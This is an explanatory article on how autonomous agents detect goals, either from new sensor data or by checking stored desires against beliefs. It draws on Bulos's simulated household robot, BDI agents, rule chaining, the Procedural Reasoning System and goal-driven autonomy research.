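# Goal-driven and data-driven reasoning in autonomous agents, and how desires come to be reflected in beliefs

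## Beliefs, desires and where an agent's goals come from

In artificial intelligence, an autonomous agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings, stores beliefs about the world, and acts without needing an instruction at every step. It can get its goals in two ways. In data-driven reasoning, it starts from new data. For example, if a temperature reading shows that the room is too cold, warming the room becomes a goal. In goal-driven reasoning, it starts from its desires and checks them one by one until it finds one that its beliefs do not show to be satisfied.

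The distinction in this form comes from a January 1996 report on goal detection by Remedios de Dios Bulos, then at the University of Sussex. Bulos wrote that in goal-driven reasoning the agent "ensures that its desires about the world are reflected in its beliefs". The phrase seems odd at first, since beliefs should reflect the world, not desires. Understanding it requires knowing the parts of the agent.

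### The household robot

Bulos tried out the ideas on a simulated household robot written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The robot looks after one room, which has a door, a window, a curtain, lights, an air conditioner, an exhaust fan, a phone, a doorbell and a recharger for the robot's battery, which runs down as it works. Temperature and sound sensors send a value whenever they detect a change, and a visual sensor reports objects as it recognises them. The robot can also take information and orders from its master, and an inference component derives further facts from those already in the database.

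A *belief* is what the agent takes to be the case. In the robot, it is a database entry that gives a property a value. For example, the entry `window(close)` is the belief that the window is closed. Such terms name data structures by their function, whether or not a machine has a mind. Beliefs can be wrong or incomplete, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of current agent designs, also describes them as the agent's own, possibly partial or inaccurate, view of its environment. The robot keeps a separate database for beliefs about the future, each with a likely time, such as a strong wind at 13:00.

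A *motive* is a standing concern. The robot has motives of self-preservation, comfort, protection and economy, as well as attending to callers and obeying its master. No single action satisfies a motive like comfort, so the robot serves it through *desires*. A desire is a state of the world that the agent wants, whether or not it is currently acting on that desire. For example, a suitable room temperature is a desire that serves comfort.

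Even a desire may lie beyond the robot's direct reach. It has no way of setting the temperature of the air by fiat. It can close the window or turn up the air conditioner, and the temperature should follow. A state that the agent can produce by its own action, such as the closed window, is a *direct goal*. The program stores direct goals together with the conditions under which they help: closing the window counts as a way to a suitable temperature when the room is cold, and would be no use if the room were hot. Some of the entries look like this in plain English:

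| Motive | Desire | When the desire applies | Direct goals that serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Sufficient power supply | When power is insufficient | Recharge the battery |
| Protection | No rain coming in | When it rains | Close the window; close the door |
| Comfort | Suitable temperature | At all times | If cold: close the window, or turn up the air conditioner |
| Economy | No spending on electricity | At all times | Turn off the lights |

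Bulos ranks the desire to save electricity as "innovative", meaning that it helps the robot do its job better or more cheaply. A sufficient power supply, by contrast, is essential to doing the job at all. There are also meta-goals, which concern the robot's own reasoning, such as resolving a conflict between two other goals.

A *goal* is a desired state that the agent has picked out as one to bring about, keep or check. The robot desires a suitable temperature all day, but that state becomes a goal only when something singles it out. Bulos uses the word more loosely, for both desires and direct goals.

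Bulos uses "intention" for what the table lists as direct goals. Most writers on agents instead follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom an *intention* is a goal or plan that the agent has committed itself to carrying out. Somebody who intends to paint the kitchen on Saturday does not reconsider the decision every hour, and buys the paint on Friday because the matter is settled. Merely wanting a freshly painted kitchen has neither effect. Agiollo and Omicini add the formal requirement that the intentions an agent adopts be consistent with one another, which its desires need not be. Bulos's "intentions" would not meet this requirement, since in a trial run the robot listed both opening the window and closing it. A list of candidate goals can include both, but an agent cannot sensibly commit to both. It is therefore clearer to call Bulos's closed window a direct goal and to keep "intention"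 for commitment in Bratman's sense.

### Planners that waited for orders

The problem Bulos took up was more than a decade old by 1996. In *Where Do Goals Come From*, Carbonell (1982) had complained that every planner of the day, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, depended on somebody else for its goals. The program sat idle until a person gave it a goal, searched only for a plan to reach that goal, and then went idle again whether or not it had found one. He gave the example of a planner stacking blocks, a standard exercise. If a danger or a more urgent need arose, the planner would keep stacking, because it could neither detect the change nor form a better goal in response.

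Carbonell's remedy was a goal generator that would run in the background, monitor the outside world and the agent's internal state, and interrupt the reasoning part of the program when hunger or a threat appeared. The reasoning part could then form a new goal, reorder its existing goals, or ignore the interruption. Carbonell also tried to sort human goals by their origin. His first list had six headings: bodily changes, changes of mood, new knowledge, events in the world, social demands, and service to other goals. He was dissatisfied with it because, although it covers nearly any goal, it is of little help to someone modelling how goals arise. His second, longer list is based more on the processes that produce goals. For example, it has a separate heading for goals that rest on inference, as when a camper infers that a grizzly bear could have caused the disturbance in the campsite and starts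 to think about safety.

Much of that second list still classifies goals by subject, from food to social rank to stamp collections. Bulos classifies them by the procedure that produces them. A goal may come from current data, forecast data, a check of the agent's own desires, or another agent's request, and each of these is a routine that one can program. This division comes closer to what Carbonell said a useful classification should do, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have one desire rather than another. The household robot's designer writes in the desires, and the robot works out which of them matter now.

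Finding a goal is also only the beginning. Bulos calls the whole process goal formulation and gives it five stages:

1. *Detection*: the agent identifies the goals that are relevant to its situation.
2. *Feasibility assessment*: it works out whether it can achieve each goal and whether the result would be worth the cost.
3. *Prioritising*: it decides which goals come before others.
4. *Evaluation*: it reviews whether to continue, suspend, modify or end its pursuit of a goal.
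5. *Modification*: it alters a goal to suit changed circumstances.

A companion report by Bulos, from the same month, describes what the program must still do after detecting a goal. In its example, the robot has registered that its power supply is insufficient and has detected the goal of a full battery. The program finds a stored plan, which is to go to the recharger, put down whatever the robot is carrying, plug in, switch on and wait until the meter reads full. It then checks the plan's "hard constraints", conditions that the robot can look up but will not act to bring about. One is that the robot has no belief that the recharger is out of order. Next, the program subtracts a cost of 76.0 points from a benefit of 209.7, both discounted to present value, which leaves 133.7, so the goal is worth pursuing. Finally, it checks that the robot has enough energy for the plan, which needs 48 units;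 the robot has 50. With 47 units, the robot would still have detected the goal, but this plan would have failed the energy test.

Data-driven and goal-driven reasoning differ in how an agent detects candidates. An agent that detects them very well may still choose badly among them.

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, the family of agent designs that grew out of Bratman's work, has a similar step. In the cycle Agiollo and Omicini describe, sensors deliver input, and a belief revision function updates the beliefs while keeping the new input from contradicting the old. An option-generation function then produces desires based on the updated beliefs and the agent's existing intentions. A filter turns the desires that look realistic and achievable into intentions, and the agent acts on the plans that go with them. Option generation corresponds only roughly to detection, because Bulos's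 robot keeps its desires permanently in the database and, on each round, lists those that now need attention instead of producing desires afresh. This outline of the cycle also does not specify whether option generation should search from the latest belief or review everything the agent wants.

### Chaining forward and backward

Both "data-driven" and "goal-driven" also have an established use in the study of inference rules, where they describe the direction in which a program works through a set of "if–then" statements. Suppose a program has three of them:

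1. If it is raining and the window is open, then rain is coming in.
2. If rain is coming in, then the carpet is getting wet.
3. If the lights are on, then the electricity meter is running.

Suppose it also has three facts: it is raining, the window is open, and the lights are on.

*Forward chaining* begins with the facts. Rain and an open window satisfy rule 1, so the program adds the fact that rain is coming in. That fact satisfies rule 2, so the program concludes that the carpet is wet. The lights satisfy rule 3, so it also concludes that the meter is running. The program stops when no rule produces a new fact. By then it has drawn every conclusion it can from the facts and rules, including conclusions nobody asked for, such as the one about the meter.

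*Backward chaining* starts with a question, such as whether the carpet is getting wet. The program looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 2, so it now has to find out whether rain is coming in. Rule 1 reduces this to two simpler questions, about the rain and the window, and the database contains the answers to both. The program concludes that the carpet is getting wet without using rule 3 or looking up the entry for the lights.

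Whether forward or backward chaining takes less work depends on the problem. Rowe's textbook chapter *Control structures for rule-based systems* recommends backward chaining where there are many more facts than conclusions of interest, and forward chaining where a few facts could lead to many conclusions, as in identifying a distant object from a description. Backward chaining also lets a program request a fact only when it needs that fact to test a conclusion. For example, loose wiring may explain why a car will not start, but wires are tedious to inspect, so it makes sense to rule out a dead battery before checking them all. Similarly, an agent whose sensors cannot take in a whole room at once needs some guide to what to look at.

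*Rules in Production Systems* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) distinguishes goal-driven reasoning from backward chaining, though the two are commonly treated as the same. Given a rule "if P then Q", a program reasons from data when it moves from the assertion of P to the assertion of Q, and from goals when it moves from the goal of establishing Q to the goal of establishing P. Forward and backward chaining describe whether the program applies its rules from condition to conclusion or from conclusion to condition. A programmer can make a program reason from goals by forward chaining, with a rule that adds the goal P when the goal Q appears in memory. Conversely, Bulos's robot runs its data-driven detection in Prolog, whose interpreter chains backward from queries. So one cannot tell from an agent's programming language or inference engine which kind of reasoning it uses to find its goals.

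### What "goal-driven" means here

In backward chaining, a goal is a statement to prove, and nobody has to want it to be true. In the example above, the goal was the statement that the carpet is wet, even though any householder would prefer it dry.

Designers of agents also use "goal-driven" to describe how an agent chooses a procedure. The Procedural Reasoning System, agent software of the 1980s, holds a library of partly worked-out plans, each with a condition for when to activate it. According to *Georgeff and Lansky* (1994), a short entry in a survey of agent architectures, these plans become active "in a goal-driven or data-driven fashion". In the goal-driven case, the agent already has a goal, such as a warmer room, and activates a plan that serves it.

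Bulos uses "goal-driven" for an earlier stage, when the robot has desires but has not yet selected any of them. The robot checks each desire against its beliefs, and if they don't show that the desire is satisfied, the desire becomes a goal. "Desire-driven" would arguably have been a better name, since the process starts with desires and produces goals. But Bulos pairs "goal-driven" with "data-driven", so this report uses "goal-driven" in Bulos's sense from here on.

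Data-driven and goal-driven reasoning are almost symmetrical. In data-driven reasoning, the agent checks, in Bulos's words, "whether its current beliefs are reflected in its desires". In goal-driven reasoning, it checks whether its desires are reflected in its beliefs. Suppose *B* is the set of property–value pairs that the agent believes and *D* is the set that it desires. A data-driven check takes a new belief (*p*, *v*) from *B* and looks in *D* for a desire that gives *p* a different value. A goal-driven check takes a desire (*p*, *v*) from *D* and looks for the same pair in *B*.

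When the room is cold, goal-driven and data-driven comparisons find the same mismatch, because *B* contains (temperature, cold) and *D* contains (temperature, suitable). But suppose the robot desires a closed door and has no belief about the door. A data-driven comparison then has no belief to start from, so it misses the desire. A goal-driven comparison starts from (door, closed), does not find it in *B*, and marks the desire as one to deal with. An agent with complete and current beliefs about everything it cared for could use whichever comparison was faster, but the household robot has too few sensors to maintain such beliefs about a whole room.

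The symmetry is only approximate, because data can trigger a desire without contradicting it. For example, rain outside threatens the motive of protection, so the robot wants to keep the rain out, even though rain is not the opposite of anything in the table.

The statement that desires should be reflected in beliefs is also ambiguous. A robot that wants the door closed could satisfy it by closing the door, seeing that it is closed and recording the fact, or by merely writing `door(close)` into its database. Bulos's program is built to do the first, since it links desires to direct goals in the room.

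## How new data gives an agent a goal

In the household robot, data-driven detection starts when something changes. The temperature falls, a sensor sends the new value, and the program goes through five steps:

1. *Sense*: a new value comes in from a sensor, or the inference component derives one.
2. *Update*: the program stores the value among its current beliefs.
3. *Compare*: it looks for a desire on which the new belief bears.
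4. *Select*: it looks up the direct goals that serve this desire and keeps those that apply under present conditions.
5. *Record*: it writes down the motive, the desire, the direct goal, the mechanism that detected it and the reason, and puts this record at the top of its list of detected goals.

Bulos names five kinds of situation in which a new belief should activate a desire:

- *The new state contradicts a desired one.* The power supply is insufficient, and the robot wants it to be sufficient.
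- *A value lies outside the desired range.* The room is cold or hot, and the robot wants a suitable temperature.
- *The state threatens a motive.* Rain threatens the protection of the house.
- *The state promotes a motive.* Morning sunshine makes the house more comfortable.
- *The state marks a time.* A desire may apply in the morning, for example, or always.

The program can detect a contradiction or an out-of-range value just by comparing values. The robot's database describes the temperature in words, so degrees have already been converted to "cold", and the program only has to check that "cold" differs from "suitable". Rain doesn't contradict any desire, so the designer has stored it as the condition that activates the desire to keep the rain out. Bulos describes the agent as reasoning about how its beliefs affect its motives, but in this case the designer did the reasoning and the program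 looks up the result.

A particular time, such as the morning, can activate a desire in the same way. "Always" differs from the other conditions on the list because it holds all day and so cannot be new information. The desire for a suitable temperature applies at all times, and the robot acts because of the mismatch with "cold".

Goal detection of this general kind existed before 1996. Bulos cites work by Wilensky and Chin in which a program stores pairs of situations and goals, and sensing a situation triggers its goal. Bulos's program puts a desire between the situation and the goal. This takes more storage, but it allows one desire to have several direct goals and preserves the reason for each.

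### Cold and rain at the same time

Suppose that two beliefs arrive together: the temperature is cold, and it is raining. The program compares "cold" with "suitable", finds the mismatch and picks out the desire for a suitable temperature. The database lists two direct goals for that desire, closing the window and turning up the air conditioner, both on the condition that the room is cold. The condition holds, so the program keeps both. Rain, meanwhile, matches the stored condition for the desire to keep the rain out, which has two direct goals of its own. The program ends up with four records:

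| New belief | Motive | Desire | Direct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: cold | Comfort | Suitable temperature | Close the window |
| Temperature: cold | Comfort | Suitable temperature | Turn up the air conditioner |
| Rain: yes | Protection | No rain coming in | Close the window |
| Rain: yes | Protection | No rain coming in | Close the door |

Closing the window appears twice because it serves two motives. The duplication is useful because it records each reason separately. If the room warms up while the rain continues, comfort no longer requires a closed window, but protection still does. A program that stored only "close the window" would have no record of the remaining reason.

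The table does not show whether the robot must do both things in a pair or only one, which it will need to know later. Either closing the window or turning up the air conditioner may be enough to warm the room, but keeping the rain out takes both a closed window and a closed door. The stored condition for closing the window also includes only the temperature, so the entry would apply even if the window were already closed, and a later stage of goal formulation would have to discard it.

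In a trial run, Bulos gave the simulated robot eight current facts, along with a forecast and an order from its master. The lighting and sound level were suitable and the phone was not ringing, as the robot desired, but the other five facts all produced goals. Two of these were the cold and the rain. Of the other three, the insufficient power supply led to the goal of recharging, the doorbell to opening the door, and the unsuitable air to opening the window. As a result, the robot's goals included both opening and closing the same window. The run shows that the matching works on one set of facts, but it does not test how well the robot would pick out goals over a day of changing conditions, or whether a simpler program would do worse.

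### Facts that trigger procedures

The Procedural Reasoning System had used a similar idea on a physical robot nine years earlier. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), Georgeff and Lansky described the system as a program with a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures under way, which they treated as the system's intentions. An interpreter ran all of these.

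Each procedure in the library has an invocation condition and a body. The body lists the steps, mostly as subgoals, so that the robot can decide on the details when it reaches each step. The condition may require a goal, a fact, or both. For example, the procedure for leaving a room starts when the robot acquires the goal of leaving it, while the procedure for dealing with an obstacle starts when the belief that there is an obstacle ahead enters the database.

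Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, give the clearest account of how the interpreter works. It repeats a short cycle:

1. It matches the invocation conditions in the library against the current beliefs and goals.
2. It chooses one or more of the matching procedures. If a new belief triggered the procedure, the procedure becomes a new intention. If the procedure serves a subgoal of work in progress, it joins the existing intention.
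3. It selects an intention and carries out the next step, which is either an action or the posting of further subgoals.
4. It returns to the matching, with whatever new beliefs and goals have come in.

The interpreter checks the database again after carrying out only part of an intention, so it can respond to a new fact before a whole plan finishes. By default, it places a new intention ahead of the existing ones. A designer can override this with procedures about the system's own reasoning, which may reorder the intentions by priority or the time available.

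The interpreter compares a stored condition with the entries in the database without deducing anything from them. Georgeff and Ingrand explain that this makes the selection fast and guarantees a certain speed of reaction. However, a fact has to be in the database in the right form. If a procedure has "fire" as its condition and the database contains only "smoke", the procedure does not start until another procedure has inferred "fire" from it. The system can run such inferences as procedures and interrupt them, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't stop it from reacting to something else.

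Georgeff and Lansky imagined the robot as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. An astronaut asks for a wrench, and the robot works out where the wrench should be, plans a route and sets off. On the way it detects a malfunction light for one of the station's jets. Dealing with the jet has a higher priority, so the robot leaves the errand, diagnoses and corrects the fault, and then goes back to fetch the wrench. The goal of repairing the jet comes entirely from the new information about the malfunction, not from any plan for getting a wrench.

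Much of this ran on Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International. Flakey planned a path to the target room, followed it through corridors and around corners, avoided obstacles, and stopped when something blocked the way completely. When it registered a jet malfunction, it interrupted whatever it was doing and began a diagnosis based on actual procedures for NASA's space shuttle. The trial is good evidence that a new belief can redirect a robot in the middle of a task. But because a person simulated the malfunction at a keyboard, the trial doesn't show whether the robot could have acquired that belief by detecting the light.

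Unlike Bulos's robot, the system need not store a desire to avoid obstacles in its database. An obstacle triggers an avoidance procedure, and Georgeff and Lansky write that a goal such as remaining safe is "implicit" in the invocation of these procedures. The programmer had that goal in mind when pairing the fact with the procedure, and the program can react without representing it. But the program then has no desire for safety to compare with its beliefs when no obstacle has appeared. Bulos's robot stores its desires explicitly, so it can start reasoning from either a desire or a belief.

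### A "goal-driven" method that starts from surprises

A later method, *goal-driven autonomy*, sounds from its name like a form of goal-driven reasoning. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced it in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* for agents in complex games and simulations, where opponents and chance events upset plans. They built it into an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events).

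The method depends on a planner that makes predictions. Given a goal, the planner produces a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, together with a sequence of expectations *χ*₁, …, *χ*ₙ, where *χ*ᵢ describes the states that the agent expects after action *a*ᵢ. While the agent carries out the plan, it goes through four steps, which Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, sets out as follows:

1. *Discrepancy detection*: the agent compares what it observes after *a*ᵢ with *χ*ᵢ. If the observation violates the expectation, it passes the discrepancy on.
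2. *Explanation generation*: it forms a hypothesis about the cause of the discrepancy.
3. *Goal formulation*: from the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state, it generates a new goal.
4. *Goal management*: it adds the new goal to those already pending, revises the set if necessary, and selects the goal to give to the planner next.

Suppose an autonomous ship has the goal of identifying the vessels around it. It expects to reach its next position undamaged, but something attacks and damages it. The damage contradicts the ship's expectation. An undetected submarine would explain the damage, so the ship forms the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. The ship then uses goal management to decide whether to pursue this goal before identifying the other vessels.

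Goal-driven autonomy, like data-driven detection, starts only when an observation comes in, but the two make different comparisons. Bulos's robot compares a belief with a desire, while ARTUE compares an observation with a prediction, and the predicted outcome may be welcome or unwelcome.

Suppose the household robot had correctly predicted a cold room at six o'clock. An agent that looks only for discrepancies would find none, even though the room is cold and its occupants are uncomfortable. If the room turned out to be pleasantly warm instead, the agent would find a discrepancy and start looking for an explanation, even though nothing needed fixing. What the agent is supposed to care about enters only at goal formulation. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) reports that ARTUE uses domain-specific rules to get from an explanation to a goal, and ranks its goals by intensity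 levels that the programmers set in advance.

The agent's goals determine what will surprise it, because its expectations come from a plan and the plan comes from a goal. A ship with a different goal would have different expectations. But the agent does not search its desires for unsatisfied ones, and a desire plays no part unless a surprise brings it up. It therefore makes sense to count goal-driven autonomy as data-driven reasoning that filters for unexpected data. Aha, one of its inventors, describes it as "anomaly-driven", which is a less confusing name.

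Bulos's comparison has no explanation step. The household robot can infer new facts, but it finds its goals by looking them up under stored conditions. Aha notes that if an agent had a function that gave the right goal for every situation it could meet, choosing a goal would be mere retrieval. Nobody can write such a function for a large or hostile environment. With an explanation step, an agent that infers a hidden submarine from an attack can at least apply a rule about submarines without directly observing one. Somebody still has to write the rule, although later researchers have used machine learning to acquire the mapping from states to goals.

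### Does forming new goals help?

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in a simulator called the TAO Sandbox. According to Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, the University of Southern California developed the simulator and naval officers use it for training. The agent controlled a ship in three scenarios. One was the scouting mission with the submarine attack. In another, the ship was carrying cargo when lightning struck an iceberg and a severe storm arose, and it had to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking vessel. In the third, it had to hunt a submarine and sweep the mines the submarine was laying.

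They concluded that ARTUE performs well and needs each of its components to do so. Klenk, Molineaux and Aha's longer study, *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (2013), tested ARTUE on scenarios from two simulations. ARTUE did better than a planner that planned only once, before starting, and better than an agent that replanned towards the original goal. The second comparison is more informative because a replanning agent also responds to new data. It can only change its plan for reaching the original goal, while ARTUE can change the goal itself.

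The design of the comparison somewhat favours ARTUE. In the storm scenario, an agent whose only goal is to deliver cargo has no reason to look for survivors, however well it replans, whereas ARTUE has rules that give it that goal. The results show that having the right additional goals available helps when something unexpected happens, which was hardly in doubt. They are weaker evidence that an agent needs a separate component to produce those goals.

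McKenney and Ruml press that objection. Removing the goal-reasoning part made ARTUE worse, but they point out that removing the carburettor would also stop an engine, and engines with fuel injection run without one. Their alternative gives the agent a single permanent goal of keeping penalties low and leaves the rest to a planner. They tested it on a simulated navy ship that protects four cargo ships from one to three submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The ship can detect a submarine only within one square. The agent receives 1 penalty point for each move, 20 for each hit on a cargo ship, and 80 for each cargo ship lost.

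The planner uses *hindsight optimisation*. Before each move, it samples 30 possible states of the world consistent with its beliefs, including the submarines' possible locations. For each move the ship could make, it finds the best-scoring continuation over five further steps in each sampled world. It then chooses the move with the best average score.

Across 200 random worlds, with three trials of 30 time steps in each, this planner had a lower average cost than every other strategy tested, except one that could see all the submarines. The ship also began to patrol, though it had no rule to do so. In one example, it first believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the cost of moving. When submarines attacked both of its cargo ships at the same time, it changed its beliefs and behaviour.

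This is a good argument that an agent can respond to surprises without a component for forming goals. It does not establish that the planner is as good as ARTUE, because the comparison did not include ARTUE. The simulated world is also small, and it does not change while the ship deliberates, however long that takes. A robot with a malfunctioning jet could not count on that. Even so, the experiment narrows the claims that can be made for goal-driven autonomy. New data must be able to change what an agent does, and forming an explicit new goal is one of several ways to do that.

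### Quick reactions and their costs

Whatever its design, an agent that finds its goals in new data can drop a task for something more urgent without waiting for instructions. Aha says this is valuable for underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact with their operators for weeks and have to deal with fishing nets, mines and currents on their own. New data can also reveal opportunities. If sunshine promotes comfort, a robot that detects the morning sun may open the curtain, even though the room was not uncomfortable before.

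Bulos was most concerned that the agent has to wait for a stimulus, and by then it may be too late. McKenney and Ruml's experiment includes a simple version of this problem, in which one rival strategy patrols in a rectangle and goes to protect a nearby cargo ship only after the ship is attacked. By then the attack has taken 20 points off the score, and a second hit destroys the ship. Planning across possible worlds did much better than this strategy, even when the planner never updated its beliefs about the submarines. The reactive strategy's crudeness may explain part of the gap, but it also had no way to act before the first hit.

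New data can also distract an agent by triggering unnecessary tasks. Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, applied the Procedural Reasoning System to a simulation of the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation. To close a valve, the program asks an astronaut to move a switch and then watches an indicator of the valve's position. The valve takes about two seconds to move, so the indicator briefly disagrees with the switch and also passes through a striped reading. Either sign can mean a fault, so each triggers a procedure. The system then has three tasks from one ordinary request, and two of them concern a fault that does not exist.

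The designers fixed this by making the checking procedures suspend themselves. The procedure for the striped reading resumes when the switch and the indicator agree, or after ten seconds, and alerts the crew only if the indicator is still striped. This avoids false alarms but delays the report of a real fault by some seconds. A jammed pressure sensor causes a related problem, since it can set off a low-pressure alarm when the pressure is normal. The alarm procedure therefore begins by requesting another reading, so that the system does not acquire a goal from a false belief.

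No such precaution helps with a fact that never reaches the database. Most of the household robot's sensors report only changes, so air that was already stale when the robot started up and stays equally stale may never produce a reading. Data-driven detection then has no belief to start from and will not give the robot the goal of opening the window. The robot would first need an observation goal to check the air, and that goal has to come from its desires.

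## How an agent checks its desires against its beliefs

Stale air that never changes gives the robot no new belief to react to. But suitable air quality is on its list of desires, and a goal-driven check starts from that list. Bulos has the robot run the check when it starts up, and again at regular intervals or when it has an opportunity. The program goes through five steps:

1. *List*: it takes the robot's desires one at a time.
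2. *Look up*: it searches the current beliefs for the desired state.
3. *Detect*: if the state is not among the beliefs, it marks the desire for attention.
4. *Select*: it chooses a direct goal that serves the desire, or an observation goal if the robot first has to find something out.
5. *Record*: it writes down the same details as in data-driven detection, but puts the record at the bottom of the list of detected goals instead of the top.

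Bulos does not explain why the records go to opposite ends of the list. The reason may be that a ringing doorbell usually needs a quicker response than anything a routine check turns up. In any case, the robot decides the order of its goals later.

To show why the check is necessary, Bulos describes a housekeeper who wants the door closed at all times for security. If the door was already open when she arrived, then, like the stale air, it gives her nothing new to react to. The doorbell might bring her to the door, where she would notice that it is open, but a burglar wouldn't ring. If she instead goes through her desires, she reaches the desire for a closed door whether or not anything has happened to the door. She realises that she doesn't know whether it is closed and goes to look.

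### Achieve, verify or maintain

The robot may fail to find "door closed" among its beliefs because it believes the door is open, or because it has no belief about the door. If it believes the door is open, it should close it. If it has no belief, it should usually look first. Bulos's companion report therefore attaches one of three labels to each goal. As a short algorithm, where (*p*, *v*) is a desired property and its value, the rule is:

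```
for each desire (p, v):
    if the agent believes p has some other value:  achieve (p, v)
    if the agent does not know the value of p:     verify (p, v)
    if the agent believes (p, v):                  maintain (p, v)
```

"Verify" is a temporary label. Once the robot has looked at the door, it believes that the door is open or that it is closed, and the goal becomes "achieve" or "maintain".

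The "maintain" line adds to the five-step check, which skips any desire already among the beliefs. A robot that believes the door is closed has nothing to do about it at the moment, but a maintenance goal gives it a reason to shut the door again after taking in a parcel. The same rule also appears in plans, where one step can cover all three possibilities. The program achieves, verifies or maintains the state depending on whether it already holds.

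Bulos's wording is looser than the algorithm. It assigns "achieve" to a desire that is "not a current belief" or is currently false. Taken literally, this includes a desire about which the robot knows nothing, so the robot would need to both close and check the same door. The algorithm uses the stricter reading because otherwise every "verify" case would also be an "achieve" case.

### The door, the rain and the lights

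Bulos illustrates the check with a robot that does not know whether the door is closed, whether it is raining or whether the lights are on. Each gap produces an observation goal:

| Motive | Desire | Observation goal |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Door closed | Observe the door |
| Protection | No rain coming in | Observe the rain |
| Economy | No spending on electricity | Observe the lights |

Only the door's observation goal concerns the desired state itself. The robot looks at the lights rather than its electricity spending, because lights that are on cost money. It looks for rain because rain is the stored condition that activates the desire to keep the rain out. The program therefore needs a link from each desire to something the robot can observe. If the robot sees rain, it has a new belief, and data-driven detection can find the goals of closing the window and the door.

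In the trial run with eight current facts, the robot knew that it was raining, so it did not need to check. It had no belief about whether the lights were on or whether there were threats from outside, so the goal-driven check gave it the goals of observing both. It believed that the lighting was suitable, but that did not mean the lights were on, since daylight can make a room bright enough without them. Its master had also ordered it to turn the lights off, so it had one goal of turning them off and another of finding out whether they were on, and it would do well to find out first.

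Bulos printed only part of the results, and both goal-driven entries in that part are observation goals. In these entries, the check directs the robot's attention, but it never leads the robot to find an open door and set out to close it.

Directing attention is useful in itself, because a room contains far more facts than a robot could collect. Most of them, such as the pattern on the curtain or the number of books on a shelf, have no bearing on its work. The robot's desires direct its attention to a few that do. Forth and Shanahan, writing about planning with sensors, note that an agent can always guarantee enough information by planning to sense more than it needs. They add that nobody would expect a real agent to work like that, and that sensing only what is necessary is much better.

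### Looking at a block to answer a question

An agent may also need to look at something to finish its reasoning. *Acting in Service of Inference (and vice versa)* (Kumar and Shapiro, 1994) gives an example with an agent built on SNePS, a system that stores beliefs, rules and actions in a single network. The agent believes that A, B and C are blocks on a table, and that red blocks are wooden. When a person asks whether A is wooden, the agent chains backward from the question and finds that A is wooden if it is a red block. It knows that A is a block but has no belief about A's colour, so it replies that it doesn't know.

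Kumar and Shapiro then give the agent two further beliefs, that looking is an action it can perform and that the way to learn the colour of something is to look at it. Given the same question, the program again finds no belief about A's colour, but it now finds the rule about looking. The agent forms the intention to look at A, checks whether looking has any preconditions, and looks. This adds the belief that A is red, from which the agent infers that A is wooden.

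Planning systems of the time usually reasoned in order to act. This agent can also act to get a belief its reasoning needs, because its rule about looking connects the missing belief with an action that would supply it. Kumar and Shapiro call this type of rule "DoWhen". They use "WhenDo" for a rule that starts from a belief the agent has just acquired, such as "whenever something is broken, fix it". Kumar and Meeden later renamed the first type "DoIf" in *A Hybrid Connectionist and BDI Architecture for Modeling Embedded Rational Agents*.

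They also considered how the two kinds of rule would apply to a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across that has to avoid obstacles. If its sensors deliver readings unprompted, three WhenDo rules are enough, one of which turns the robot right when its left side is blocked. If the robot has to decide to sense, its plan needs an explicit perceiving step before it chooses a direction. A designer therefore needs to know how a robot's sensors work before deciding how to write down its desires.

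The SNePS agent has no desire for A to be wooden. It searches because a person asked a question, and finding that A is green would be just as useful as finding that it is red. Bulos's robot, by contrast, gets its questions from its desires. If it desires a closed door, it asks whether the door is closed, and it looks if it has no answer on record.

Not every question is worth checking. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) connects the need for information with decisions that an agent has to postpone. Its planner, Cassandra, prepares separate branches for different possible outcomes, and a goal to know whether something is true arises because the agent must later choose between the branches. For a combination safe, Cassandra would have a branch for each possible combination and would need the combination to decide which branch to follow, whereas the usual view treats knowing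 the combination as a requirement for opening the safe.

This is a roundabout way to open a safe, but it gives a good test of whether to look. An agent should look if what it finds could change what it does. In another of the paper's examples, a driver has to get to Evanston and doesn't know whether Western Avenue is blocked. Ashland will get her there either way, and if she plans to take it regardless, she has no reason to find out about Western. The household robot does have a reason to look at the door, because it would close an open door and leave a closed one alone.

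### When a belief is missing

How an agent checks its desires against its beliefs depends on how it treats facts missing from its database. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the two standard policies. The *closed-world assumption* treats any missing fact as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown, so the agent has to sense whether it is true.

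Suppose that the robot wants the door closed and its database has no entry for the door. A closed-world program concludes that "door closed" is false and sets the goal of closing it. An open-world program sets the goal of looking. What happens next depends on the actual door:

| | Missing entry counts as false | Missing entry counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Door is open | Robot closes it | Robot looks, then closes it |
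| Door is closed | Robot sets out to close a closed door | Robot looks, then leaves it alone |

If the door is open, the closed-world robot acts correctly without having to look first. If the door is closed, the robot makes a pointless trip, and it could do harm if a single button switches the door between open and closed.

The closed-world policy has a worse consequence when the designer words the desire negatively. Suppose the robot wants the door *not to be open*. The database has no entry for an open door, so the program concludes that the door is not open and the desire is satisfied. The robot therefore neither acts nor checks the door, even though it may be open. When the same desire is worded positively, the same gap in the robot's knowledge makes it do unnecessary work.

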